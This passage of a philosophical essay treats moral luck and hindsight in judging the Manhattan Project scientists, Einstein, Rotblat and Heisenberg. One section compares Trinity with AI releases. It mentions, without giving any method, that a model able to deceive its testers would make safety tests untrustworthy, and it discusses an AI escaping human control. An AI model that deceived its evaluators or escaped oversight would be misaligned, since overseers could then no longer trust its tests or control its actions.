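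Fallout reached inhabited islands in the Marshalls and made many islanders ill. It also fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died later that year.

Ord doubts that the Trinity scientists managed their risk successfully. With so much at stake, he says, the chance of a major error in their calculation should have been below 1%. He notes that a major error later occurred in a fairly similar case, Castle Bravo, even though the scientists there had more experience of fusion and had spent longer on their calculation.

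But the Bravo designers were trying to predict how large an explosion would be, whereas those who studied ignition were trying to find out whether a reaction could spread at all. The Bravo designers also left out a reaction that turned out to matter, while the 1946 report, at least, deliberately overstated every reaction it considered. An error that triples a bomb's yield would make little difference to the margins Bethe described. It would matter more if, as Fermi feared, there was a process nobody had thought of.

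Using Bravo to criticise the Trinity scientists also risks hindsight bias, because they could not have known in 1945 what would happen in 1954. Bravo can show that such calculations were less reliable than physicists believed, but a critic who faults the Trinity scientists needs evidence that they should have realised this in 1945.

Otherwise the comparison looks like another case of resultant luck. Both groups relied on an assumption about nuclear physics that they had reason to believe, and only one of the assumptions was false. If results don't affect blame, any difference in blame between the groups depends on how carefully they checked and what they risked. The Trinity scientists might be more to blame, even though the air did not ignite, because they risked far more lives on being right.

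### From Trinity to GPT-4

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares Trinity with OpenAI's 2023 release of its language model GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and acquiring resources without human help, but that more research was needed to characterise the risks fully. Häggström finds this "eerily similar" to the last sentence of the Konopinski report. He argues that in both cases the people in charge went ahead with a risk to everyone while the experts were still asking for more research.

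The Konopinski report came out in 1946, a year after Trinity, but Häggström presents it as if the project had received it before the test and tested the bomb anyway. This mistake weakens the parallel but doesn't invalidate it, because physicists who wanted further work in 1946 are unlikely to have had better evidence in 1945.

A bigger difference is that the Trinity scientists had a well-tested theory of what they feared, while OpenAI had to rely mostly on testing the model. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a released model will meet, and that a model able to deceive its testers would make the results untrustworthy. In this respect, the case for GPT-4's safety rested on a weaker kind of evidence than the case for Trinity's, even if the danger from GPT-4 was in fact very small.

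AI companies also take the risk again with each new model. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that people accept a 2% chance of extinction from a single release. The chance of surviving 35 such releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. The nuclear programme faced a milder version of this problem, and Bethe insisted that scientists study the danger again before testing any improved bomb.

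The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT have proposed that AI companies calculate a figure like the one attributed to Compton. Their "Compton constant" is the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark's calculation gave about 90%. He says it isn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He wants several of them to agree on a method and apply it, because he thinks this would create political pressure for safety.

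The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to do the calculation. AI Impacts notes that AI researchers have no agreed method for estimating extinction risk, and lists expert estimates from about 1% to near certainty. Companies that must produce a number could choose whatever assumptions make it small, and the result might look more scientific than admitting ignorance. The proposal's name adds to this worry, since Compton's figure probably never came from a calculation of probability.

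A published estimate could still help people judge the builders fairly. The experiments on hindsight suggest that people who know the result tend to infer the odds from it. If a company had to state its estimate and its reasons before a release, later judges could examine those instead. They could blame a company for careless reasoning after a safe release and excuse a careful one after an accident. For that purpose the reasons matter more than the number, and a company could publish them even if it could not defend a specific number.

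### A thousand worlds with only successful gambles

Castle Bravo had surviving victims and investigators. If Trinity had ignited the atmosphere, no one would have survived, so people can only look back on gambles with human extinction that succeeded.

Suppose that in each of 1,000 worlds like ours, a laboratory releases a model that has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The outcomes are independent because they depend on how training happened to go in each world. Everyone dies in about 100 worlds, and about 900 survive. Historians in the surviving worlds can truthfully write that critics predicted a disaster that never came, and many will conclude that the critics were alarmists. If historians could compare all 1,000 worlds, they would see that the laboratories had taken a terrible risk, but no one is left in the destroyed worlds to give evidence of it.

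Historians who know that the risk was 10% can learn nothing more about it from surviving. It is harder to say what they should conclude if they don't know the risk. Suppose there are another 1,000 worlds in which each release has only a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and a surviving historian cannot tell which group her world belongs to. Before the first release, her world is equally likely to be in either group.

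| Releases so far | Surviving worlds at 10% risk | Surviving worlds at 0.1% risk | Share of survivors in the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 20 | 122 | 980 | 11% |

If she reasons like someone picked at random from the surviving worlds, one safe release should barely change her mind, but twenty should make her fairly confident that the risk is low.

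People who distrust this reasoning point out that she was bound to find that her world had survived, however high the risk was, because if it had been destroyed she would not be there to collect the evidence. They may add that if only one world exists, she should not treat herself as a random draw from thousands. On this view she should stay at 50%, even after twenty releases. AI Impacts raises a similar doubt about an argument that particle colliders are safe because natural collisions have not already destroyed us. That argument may ignore the "anthropic shadow", which is the absence from survivors' records of events that nobody survives.

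On the other side, the philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, yet he would be foolish not to suspect that they missed on purpose. This seems right, and it suggests that survival can be evidence even when nobody could have observed the alternative. The example fits people who were alive before the gamble better than those born afterwards, since the prisoner was alive before anyone fired and knew that he might die. But both sides can agree that a single success is very weak evidence of a low risk, since even the more generous reckoning moves the historian's estimate only from 50% to 47%.

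Trinity differs from the thousand worlds because the bomb would ignite the air either every time or never. A contributor to *Forestalling atmospheric ignition*, an online discussion, suggests that surviving one test therefore settles the question. This is true for bombs of the same kind, because nobody would be alive if that bomb could have ignited the air under those conditions. But the physicists lacked this fact about nitrogen before the test, and it doesn't show how strong their evidence was, so it can't show that the decision was a good one.

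Some evidence does not depend on our having survived. Bethe observed that the elements in air and water are also abundant in stars, and would burn up there if they reacted easily at such temperatures. He treated this only as support for his main argument, since the temperatures inside stars were themselves a matter of theory. Physicists who studied the safety of a collider in 1999 made a similar argument from the Moon, which has withstood constant bombardment by cosmic rays. Smaller disasters also provide such evidence. People lived to investigate Castle Bravo, so we can learn something from its lithium error about how often such calculations fail, whereas we can learn very little from having avoided extinction.

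### Blameworthy with no one left to blame

Suppose the executives in one of the 100 destroyed worlds were reckless. They can still deserve blame, even though they die along with everyone who could have accused them and nobody ever blames them. A man who poisons the only other person on a remote island and then dies in a storm deserves blame for the murder, even if no one ever learns that either of them existed.

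The executives are blameworthy even if nobody survives to resent them. Being blameworthy may mean being a fitting target for other people's resentment, but it doesn't require actual accusers. If it did, a murderer could reduce his guilt by killing the witnesses. The executives were a fitting target at the moment of release, when eight billion people could have resented them, and they would still be one if anybody had survived.

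If results do not affect blame, the executives' guilt was complete before anyone died. Someone who thinks results do affect blame has to say that the executives became guiltier as they and everyone else died. That sounds odd, but ordinary cases can have the same feature. If a reckless driver dies in a crash and his victim dies in hospital the next day, people who think results matter will presumably count her death against him, even though he died first.

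Extinction removes everything that usually follows from being to blame. The executives cannot apologise, compensate anyone, or feel the agent-regret that Williams thought even a faultless driver should feel. The possibility of extinction also distorts the incentives of anyone who cares how history will remember them. A laboratory head who takes a 10% risk of killing a thousand people faces a 10% chance of disgrace, but one who takes a 10% risk of killing everyone faces none, because historians will admire the decision if the gamble succeeds and no historians will be left if it fails. Blame can discourage such a gamble only if people express it before the result, when the risk is all they can judge.

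## Oppenheimer: a historical verdict that kept changing

People have judged J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the atomic bomb, more often than any of his colleagues, and have changed their minds about him several times. What he did during the war stayed the same, but a later judgment could still be better than an earlier one if people had learned more about what he knew and did. A new judgment might instead reflect how things turned out, a change in values, or politics.

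### A hero and then a security risk

In the autumn of 1945 Oppenheimer was a hero. *Why the fascination with Oppenheimer?* (Ryan Dahn, Physics Today, 2023) traces the physicists' fame partly to William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter who had watched the Trinity test and put the physicists at the centre of his articles. The government's first public account of the project, the Smyth Report, also described the physicists in detail and played down the chemists, engineers and metallurgists. All of this was new to the public, which had known nothing about the project before Hiroshima. But much of the admiration must have come from the result, Japan's surrender within a week of the second bomb.

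Dahn points out that weapons designers rarely become famous. People who ask whether the firebombing of Dresden or Tokyo was justified usually blame generals and politicians, and rarely the inventors of the firebomb. Oppenheimer apparently did not feel that this excused him. When he met President Truman in October 1945, he said he had blood on his hands. This annoyed Truman, who thought the responsibility was his own. This excuse is weaker for AI companies, because they usually decide for themselves when to release what they have built.

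In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme, revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, which ended his career as a government adviser. According to *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, U.S. says* (2022), the commission found "fundamental defects" in his character. It cited his past ties to communists, many of which the army had known about when it put him in charge of Los Alamos. By then, though, the United States was in the middle of a Red Scare, and Oppenheimer had made powerful enemies by opposing a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

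Politics therefore explains this change much better than new evidence does. Oppenheimer's enemies thought he had been too reluctant to build the hydrogen bomb, and the commission did not condemn him for having built the atomic bomb.

### Rehabilitation in 1963 and 2022

Nine years later the same commission gave Oppenheimer its Enrico Fermi Award, partly for his leadership of Los Alamos. President Kennedy had approved the award before his assassination, and Lyndon Johnson presented it in December 1963. Nobody had learned much about Oppenheimer's wartime work since 1954. But the Red Scare had faded, and the commission had a new chairman, Glenn Seaborg, who had worked on the Manhattan Project. The award did not restore Oppenheimer's clearance, and he died in 1967 without it.

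In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's work, vacated the commission's 1954 decision. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, Granholm (2022) said that the commission had violated its own regulations and that more evidence of its bias had since come to light. In her order, she added that the commission's leaders had wanted to discredit Oppenheimer in public debates about nuclear weapons. According to DT Next's *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, historians had long lobbied for the reversal.

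New evidence played a larger part here than in 1954 or 1963, but it can't explain the delay. One of the commission's lawyers had concluded, after an internal review, that "the system failed" and had done Oppenheimer a substantial injustice. The commission closed in January 1975, so the government had known of that conclusion for more than 47 years before Granholm acted.

Senator Patrick Leahy said people would "resoundingly" condemn such a hearing today, which suggests that values had changed as well. But Granholm's main complaint was that the commission had broken rules that already applied in 1954, so it didn't depend on modern values. Her department also had some interest in Oppenheimer's good name. In her statement, she credited him with planting the seeds of its national laboratories, which she called "the crown jewels" of American research.

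The 2022 decision corrected a ruling about loyalty and procedure. It did not address whether Oppenheimer should have built the bomb or advised the government to use it. Someone who thinks the bombing of Hiroshima was a crime could still consistently welcome the decision.

### The 2023 film

Seven months later, Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* brought those questions back to a huge audience. It drew on Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's 2005 biography, so specialists learned little from the film. Some critics objected that it shows neither the victims in Japan nor the New Mexicans who lived downwind of the Trinity test. That objection, too, rests mainly on a view about whose suffering a story about the bomb should include.

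Dahn thinks people remember the Manhattan Project's physicists because they expect scientists to be morally upright, and because the physicists expressed their unease eloquently. After the test, Kenneth Bainbridge told Oppenheimer, "Now we are all sons of bitches." Many of the project's scientists had also asked the government to demonstrate the bomb somewhere harmless first. But Dahn warns against being too impressed because, he says, the scientists' qualms did not affect the course of the war, none of their protests reached Truman's desk, and the government always intended to use the bomb once it was ready.

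This is a good reason not to credit the protesters with changing anything, but it shouldn't make us think less of them for protesting, because they didn't control what reached Truman. Dahn's warning applies more strongly to those who expressed unease only after the bombs had fallen. Before Hiroshima, Oppenheimer had the chance to advise against using the bomb on a city, and he advised the government to go ahead.

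### What the scientists advised in June 1945

In the spring of 1945 the secretary of war set up the Interim Committee to advise him on atomic policy. The physicists Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Oppenheimer made up its scientific panel, and Oppenheimer signed the panel's report on 16 June. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) acknowledged that other scientists wanted a purely technical demonstration. But the panel could propose none likely to end the war, and concluded that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

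The scientists who disagreed were mostly at the project's laboratory in Chicago. Five days earlier, a committee of seven of them, chaired by James Franck, had completed a report. Its members included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, who later headed the commission. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science. Only an international agreement could then protect American cities, but other countries would hardly trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it on civilians.

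They therefore proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of United Nations representatives. The United States could still use the bomb against Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. To readers who thought international control was hopeless, they argued that an arms race was then inevitable and that the United States should delay revealing the bomb to build a longer lead.

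Both groups denied having special authority in politics, but Franck and his colleagues thought they were obliged to speak up because they knew of a danger that most of humanity didn't. Compton and his colleagues recommended a military use of the bomb, then immediately wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems. The Franck Report is much better argued. Compton's letter doesn't explain why a demonstration would fail, though it could have given reasons such as the risk that the bomb would not go off or the small number of bombs available.

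Events later supported each side on one point. Franck and his colleagues had guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. They had doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight, but Japan surrendered on 15 August 1945. Historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender, since the Soviet Union had declared war on Japan on 8 August.

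Japan's surrender was not certain. On the night before the emperor broadcast it, a group of army officers occupied the palace grounds and tried to stop him. If they had succeeded and Japan had fought on for another year, the bombs would have killed at least 110,000 people, by Dahn's low estimate, without ending the war. Many people who now defend Oppenheimer's advice would presumably call it a disastrous misjudgment. Yet he would have signed the same letter for the same reasons, so how good his advice looks today depends partly on the officers' failure.

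If Dahn is right that the government would have used the bomb anyway, the panel's letter made no difference to the deaths either. Under Michael Zimmerman's distinction between the scope and degree of responsibility, the four physicists may have fewer deaths to answer for than people suppose without being any less to blame for their advice, because when they gave it they had reason to think it might matter. The government also ignored their recommendation to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb beforehand and ask for suggestions about cooperation. In July, Truman mentioned to Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

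### One switch and one officer

The physicists' reputation has also benefited because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. If one had destroyed London or Leningrad in 1962, Oppenheimer would probably not have received the Enrico Fermi Award the following year. Unlike the ignition of the atmosphere that some physicists had feared, such a war would probably have left many people alive to blame him.

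Nuclear weapons nearly went off several times. On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Wellerstein (2013) describes in *The final switch* how one of them came close to exploding. As the aircraft twisted, it pulled out a pin that was supposed to come out only if the crew removed it. As the bomb fell, its power came on, its timer ran and its parachute opened, and when it hit the ground it produced the signal to fire. A single switch, still in its "safe" position, prevented a nuclear explosion. Reports published by the National Security Archive (2022) confirm that engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapon's safety, had worked this out within weeks.

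The Sandia engineers knew of some thirty incidents in which the same kind of switch had moved by accident. They noted in an internal film, though, that some people could say the bomb had worked exactly as designed, since designers fit several safety devices because some may fail. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told officials in 1963 that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".

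The Goldsboro bomb would have exploded by accident, but in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear weapon on purpose. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) includes it among 13 incidents of near nuclear use. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to make the submarine, B-59, surface. Moscow had known they might do this but had not told the crew. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and wanted to attack with a nuclear torpedo.

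On the squadron's other three submarines, the captain and the political officer could have authorised a launch by themselves. On B-59, a third senior officer also had to agree. Vasili Arkhipov persuaded Savitsky to wait for orders from Moscow. By one account, the deputy political officer gave him some help.

Calling this luck need not insult Arkhipov, because resultant luck is relative to the person whose responsibility is in question. Arkhipov stayed calm when his captain did not, and Arms Control Wonk (2019) credits him with a sense of common humanity. He controlled what he said to Savitsky, so he can take credit for it. Oppenheimer had no control over whether a sensible officer would be on board B-59 seventeen years after Trinity, so for him Arkhipov's good judgment was as much a matter of luck as the switch at Goldsboro.

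### Luck or deterrence

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". Sherwin, Oppenheimer's biographer, later wrote a history of the Cuban missile crisis. In a review of the book, *Saved By Accident*, Ambinder sums up its explanation of the peaceful ending as "dumb luck". Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, complains that policymakers and military leaders have long acknowledged the role of luck while scholars have failed to account for it. He thinks a survivability bias has distorted the scholars' work.

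Other scholars think the record has a better explanation. Bruno Tertrais, a French specialist in nuclear strategy, holds that nuclear weapons have prevented war because leaders fear retaliation. He finds the alternative explanations unsatisfying and has denied that any incident since 1945 came close to causing a nuclear war. In *How Dangerous?*, Gavin (2020) makes a related case against alarmism. He notes that no one has used the bomb again despite countless crises, and even wars involving nuclear-armed states, and that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban missile crisis.

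The absence of nuclear war is some evidence for this view, though less than it may seem. Suppose there were a 1% chance each year that someone would use a nuclear weapon in war. The probability of getting from 1945 to 2026 without that happening would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%. If the annual chance were 0.1%, the probability would be about 92%. So an annual risk ten times lower makes 81 years without nuclear war only about twice as likely.

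We could learn more from near misses, but only if we know how near they were. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite warning of five American missiles as a false alarm. Many accounts say that he prevented a nuclear war. Lewis and colleagues list the incident but concede that someone higher in the chain of command might have reached the same conclusion. Goldsboro was certainly close to an explosion, but Tertrais could reply that an accident in North Carolina would not have been a war. Fear of retaliation probably helped keep Kennedy and Khrushchev from attacking each other deliberately. But it had no bearing on whether the switch at Goldsboro held, and Savitsky wanted to attack even though he expected to die.

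Even if deterrence explains the whole record, the physicists can't simply take credit for it, because they did not design the policies that made it work or control the leaders who followed them. A defender of Oppenheimer would need to show that in 1945 he had good reason to expect something of the kind. The panel hinted at this in its letter, writing that military use might improve international prospects and that preventing war mattered more than eliminating one weapon, but it gave no argument. Franck and his colleagues had considered whether fear of overwhelming retaliation would protect the United States, and thought it would not, because a frightened enemy might be tempted to strike first. They may have been wrong, but they gave reasons that a reader could examine at the time.

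### Leaving the verdict to history

People who face a hard choice sometimes say that history will judge them. In *We All Think History Will Be on Our Side*, the historian Priya Satia (2020) argues that this is dangerous because leaving moral judgment to the future lets people do things they already know to be dubious. Her main examples come from the British Empire, whose defenders knew it was destructive but believed it served progress. In 1937 Winston Churchill denied that a great wrong had been done to the native peoples of America and Australia, on the ground that a stronger race had taken their place.

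Satia admits that the same idea has given people courage. The American civil rights leader John Lewis believed he owed future generations an account of what he had done. But anyone can claim to be on the right side of history, and Satia notes that Xi Jinping and supporters of Donald Trump have also expected history's approval.

In *On the Judgment of History*, the historian Joan Scott (2021) calls the belief behind such appeals a fantasy of inevitable progress, in which the future is sure to be wiser than the present. She is equally sceptical of relying on the state to deliver history's justice, because people are always struggling for power within it. Oppenheimer's case supports her scepticism about the state. The Atomic Energy Commission disgraced him and then honoured him within a decade, and in 1963 and 2022 the government was partly restoring a reputation it had damaged.

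Although the verdict on Oppenheimer kept changing, some judgments of him are better than others. The case for vacating the 1954 decision was strong, and historians helped make it by finding out what had happened. They could do this because they asked whether the commission had treated him fairly under the rules and evidence it had. Asking whether his advice on the hydrogen bomb had turned out well would have meant judging the hearing by later events.

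Satia's own advice is harder to apply to dangerous technology. She wants people to do what their ordinary moral compass tells them is right, "without the calculus of future effect". This is a good answer to an official who excuses cruelty today with the promise of progress later. But someone deciding whether to test a bomb or release an AI model has to think about future effects, because the danger lies in them. They can weigh the effects they can foresee without counting on the approval of people who will know how it turned out. Franck and his colleagues did roughly this in June 1945, and readers could have criticised their reasoning before anyone knew whether the bomb would work.

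## The German bomb that was never built: Einstein, Rotblat and Heisenberg

Many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb, especially refugees from Hitler, joined the project because they feared that Germany would get the weapon first. But Germany was not close to building one. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) concludes that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed. During the war it spent about 10 million marks on nuclear research and 2 billion on the V-2 rocket. When this became known, it changed how people judged the scientists on both sides. The Allied physicists' main reason for making the bomb no longer held, and the German physicists could point out that they had never made one.

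### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed the warning to President Roosevelt now known as the Einstein–Szilard letter. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years, according to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022). Einstein told Roosevelt that work on uranium might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" (quoted in CounterPunch's *Einstein's Atomic Regrets*, 2019).

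The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Nuclear fission was a German discovery, and The New York Review of Books reports that German scientists, including the chemist Paul Harteck, were telling the army about uranium explosives by the end of April 1939. By August the army had a research programme. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have been able to build a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined project by about the middle of 1940, although they think a uranium bomb was beyond its means throughout the war.

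Einstein came to regret the letter. The American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project* quotes him as telling *Newsweek* that if he had known the Germans would not succeed, "I would have done nothing". *Time* dates the *Newsweek* article to 1947.

Taken alone, that remark means only that the letter was wrong given the facts. In 1952 Einstein defended it given the evidence he had at the time, telling a Japanese magazine that he had been well aware of the danger to mankind but "did not see any other way out" (quoted in National Geographic, 2017). The two remarks are consistent, and people usually say "had I known" to excuse what they did.

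But at a Nobel dinner in New York in December 1945, Einstein said that the physicists who had helped to make the bomb were troubled by a feeling of responsibility, "not to say guilt". That sounds more like the agent-regret of Williams's blameless lorry driver. Einstein spent the rest of his life warning people about nuclear weapons, but this is only weak evidence of what he felt, since someone who had nothing to do with the letter could have campaigned for the same reasons.

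Unlike the lorry driver, who never chose to endanger a child, Einstein knowingly encouraged a dangerous project. If the risk was unjustified, he had reason to feel guilt and not just agent-regret. Belfield regards the project as a tragic mistake but says the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning on what they could know beforehand. One reader replied that even calling it a mistake shows some hindsight bias, because a murderous regime might have got the bomb first. The defence seems strong for 1939, at least, because even a modest chance of a German bomb was reason enough for Einstein and Szilard to warn the president.

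The letter's effect is also hard to judge. Roosevelt didn't approve a full programme until October 1941, more than two years later, and Einstein called his own part "quite indirect". Belfield suggests that the scientists' advocacy as a whole may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. He speculates that if the weapons had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, countries might have had a better chance of agreeing to control them.

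Einstein's luck was mostly luck in results. Germany made its decisions about the bomb after he had signed the letter, and he had no influence over them. If Germany had started a serious plutonium project in 1940, people might now remember the same letter as the warning that saved the world. He also had some luck in his circumstances, since few other physicists were famous enough to get a president's attention with a letter.

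### What the Allies could have found out

Ignorance is a weaker excuse when the truth was easy to learn. Popp and colleagues point out that German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic radiation during the war. Many of the authors were people whom any German bomb project would have needed, and they evidently had time for other research. Heisenberg published a book on cosmic rays, from which Soviet scientists concluded that Germany was not working on a bomb.

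A few people on the Allied side read this evidence in much the same way. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, followed the German journals in the first years of the war and recalled that "on the whole, my findings were reassuring". In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs reported that recent German papers related to nuclear work mostly dealt with minor matters. In March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to a security officer about a German paper that, taken at face value, suggested the Germans were far behind, but he warned that it might instead show "a feigned or an enforced ignorance".

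Popp and colleagues already knew the outcome when they picked out these clues, which invites hindsight bias. But the 1942 report and Oppenheimer's letter date from the war itself, so at least some people could see the signs at the time. The signs were a good reason to look harder, though Popp and colleagues agree that no careful intelligence officer would have treated them as proof. They say the Americans probably never studied the German journals systematically, which would have cost almost nothing compared with the Manhattan Project. So by about 1943 the Allied scientists' mistake about Germany was not simply bad luck. The failure belongs mainly to the people who ran the project, because most of the physicists at Los Alamos could not have organised such a study themselves.

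### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British team under James Chadwick. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use one. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, Rotblat recalled General Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. But he stayed for about another eight months.

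Rotblat told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he finally decided to leave when he heard from Chadwick, late in 1944, that Germany had no large bomb project. An American intelligence mission called Alsos had found the evidence in Strasbourg. When Rotblat asked to go, security officers produced a thick file and accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that conversations in the file were invented, but the officers still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

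The story is probably a little too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that the project partly pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and Chadwick, who was quarrelling with Groves about French scientists, had an interest in removing all non-British members of his team. Rotblat's wife was also trapped in Poland. Rotblat cautioned that he was leaving out "extraneous personal elements" that might be important. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) adds that some of his papers contradict parts of his account.

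Brown's argument suggests that leaving was easier for Rotblat, but it casts less doubt on his reason for leaving. Someone can resign on principle even if his employer would be glad to see him go. But the argument makes Rotblat a less reliable standard for judging his colleagues, because nobody was trying to remove most of them.

In 1995 Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize equally with the Pugwash Conferences, the meetings on nuclear disarmament that he had helped to found. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, the Nobel committee honoured efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons and eventually eliminate them. That describes his work in the decades after 1944 much better than his departure that year, which did nothing to stop the bomb. The Atlantic was still dangerous when he sailed that December. His decision to leave would have been just as good if a submarine had sunk his ship,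 but there would have been no Pugwash and no prize for him, and few people would have learned why he had left.

### Those who stayed

Rotblat thought that the scientists with a social conscience stayed most often because they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others believed that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought that most of the scientists on the project had no moral scruples about the work.

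Rotblat's colleagues may not have had the same evidence. Chadwick had told Rotblat about Germany privately, and in a comment on Wellerstein's article, the historian Stan Norris writes that Groves tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working. Rotblat was lucky in his circumstances, because a friend told him what others could only guess. In a 1998 interview, however, he said that he had doubted the German threat from the moment he arrived. He could see how enormous an effort the bomb required, even from a country whose industry the war had not touched, and so could everyone else at Los Alamos. He had kept working because he couldn't rule out a German shortcut. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, nobody needed secret intelligence to know that there would be no German bomb.

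From then on, the original mistake no longer excused anyone. Suppose a man drives at twice the speed limit because his passenger seems to be having a heart attack. If they learn at the hospital that it was indigestion, the mistake excuses his speeding. But if the passenger recovers halfway there and tells him so, he has to decide again whether to speed. If he keeps speeding and hits someone, his fear when he set off is no defense. In the same way, Einstein's ignorance in 1939 can excuse the letter but not anyone's work at Los Alamos in June 1945.

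Some of the scientists did reconsider whether to continue. Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, called a meeting early in 1945 titled "Impact of the Gadget". In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, he recalled that perhaps twenty people met in a cold laboratory building to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer had advised him not to hold the meeting, but came and dominated it. Delegates were about to meet in San Francisco to organise the United Nations. The physicists feared that the army would keep an untested bomb secret, and that the delegates would plan the peace without knowing such a weapon was possible. They agreed to finish the bomb so that it could be demonstrated before the conference.

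Wilson later called this a "rationalization", and it does look like one. The delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, almost three weeks before the first test, so the new reason no longer applied by the time the bomb was ready. The physicists also could not ensure that the government would demonstrate the bomb instead of dropping it on a city. Still, they had asked the right question, and one of them could have objected after the signing.

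Richard Feynman had worked with Wilson at Princeton before both went to Los Alamos. In a 1981 BBC interview, he said that he had started working on the bomb because of the German danger, and that it didn't occur to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated. He said, "I simply didn't think, okay?" and called his failure to reconsider immoral.

Feynman's judgment of himself seems fair, because nothing outside his control hid the German surrender from him. Popp and colleagues write that by 1944 the project had cost so much, and had such momentum, that stopping was out of the question. That helps explain why he didn't think about it, but money already spent is a poor reason to finish a weapon that has lost its purpose.

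He neglected a duty to reconsider, though, and reconsidering need not have led him to leave. The war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, and someone who thought it through and stayed for that reason may have been no more to blame than Rotblat. Szilard stayed on the project and in July 1945 organised a petition against using the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. Those who stayed are more to blame only if they ignored the change or gave themselves a bad reason for disregarding it. Forty years later, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee that he "would not behave in the same way" another time.

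### Farm Hall

From July 1945 to January 1946, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. They included Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theoretical physicist, and his close colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Walker reports in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that when they heard about Hiroshima, Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, felt personally responsible for the deaths and said he had once contemplated suicide over what his discovery might lead to. Hahn had done nothing wrong by splitting uranium in 1938, so his is a clearer case of agent-regret than Einstein's.

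The others soon began to discuss why Germany had no bomb. Weizsäcker suggested that "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle", and that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Hahn answered at once that he didn't believe this. Erich Bagge, one of the younger physicists, later called it absurd and said it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of them all. Heisenberg said that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to be working on a reactor and not a bomb. But he also said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men, which sounds more like fear of promising too much than a refusal to arm Hitler.

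In 1956, the journalist Robert Jungk published a more flattering version in a bestseller based partly on interviews with Heisenberg and Weizsäcker. He claimed that the Germans had chosen not to build a bomb and were therefore morally superior to the Americans. Jungk later called the book an example of wishful thinking, according to Ryan Dahn's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022).

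The wartime record gives Weizsäcker's claim little support. In Birmingham in the spring of 1940, Peierls and Otto Frisch worked out in a few days that nearly pure uranium-235 could make a bomb, and wrote a memorandum that the British government could act on. Popp and colleagues find that nobody in Germany produced an equivalent. The German army's February 1942 report on its uranium research contained praise for plutonium as a possible explosive but no work on how a bomb would function. That June, according to German History in Documents and Images, the researchers told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had.

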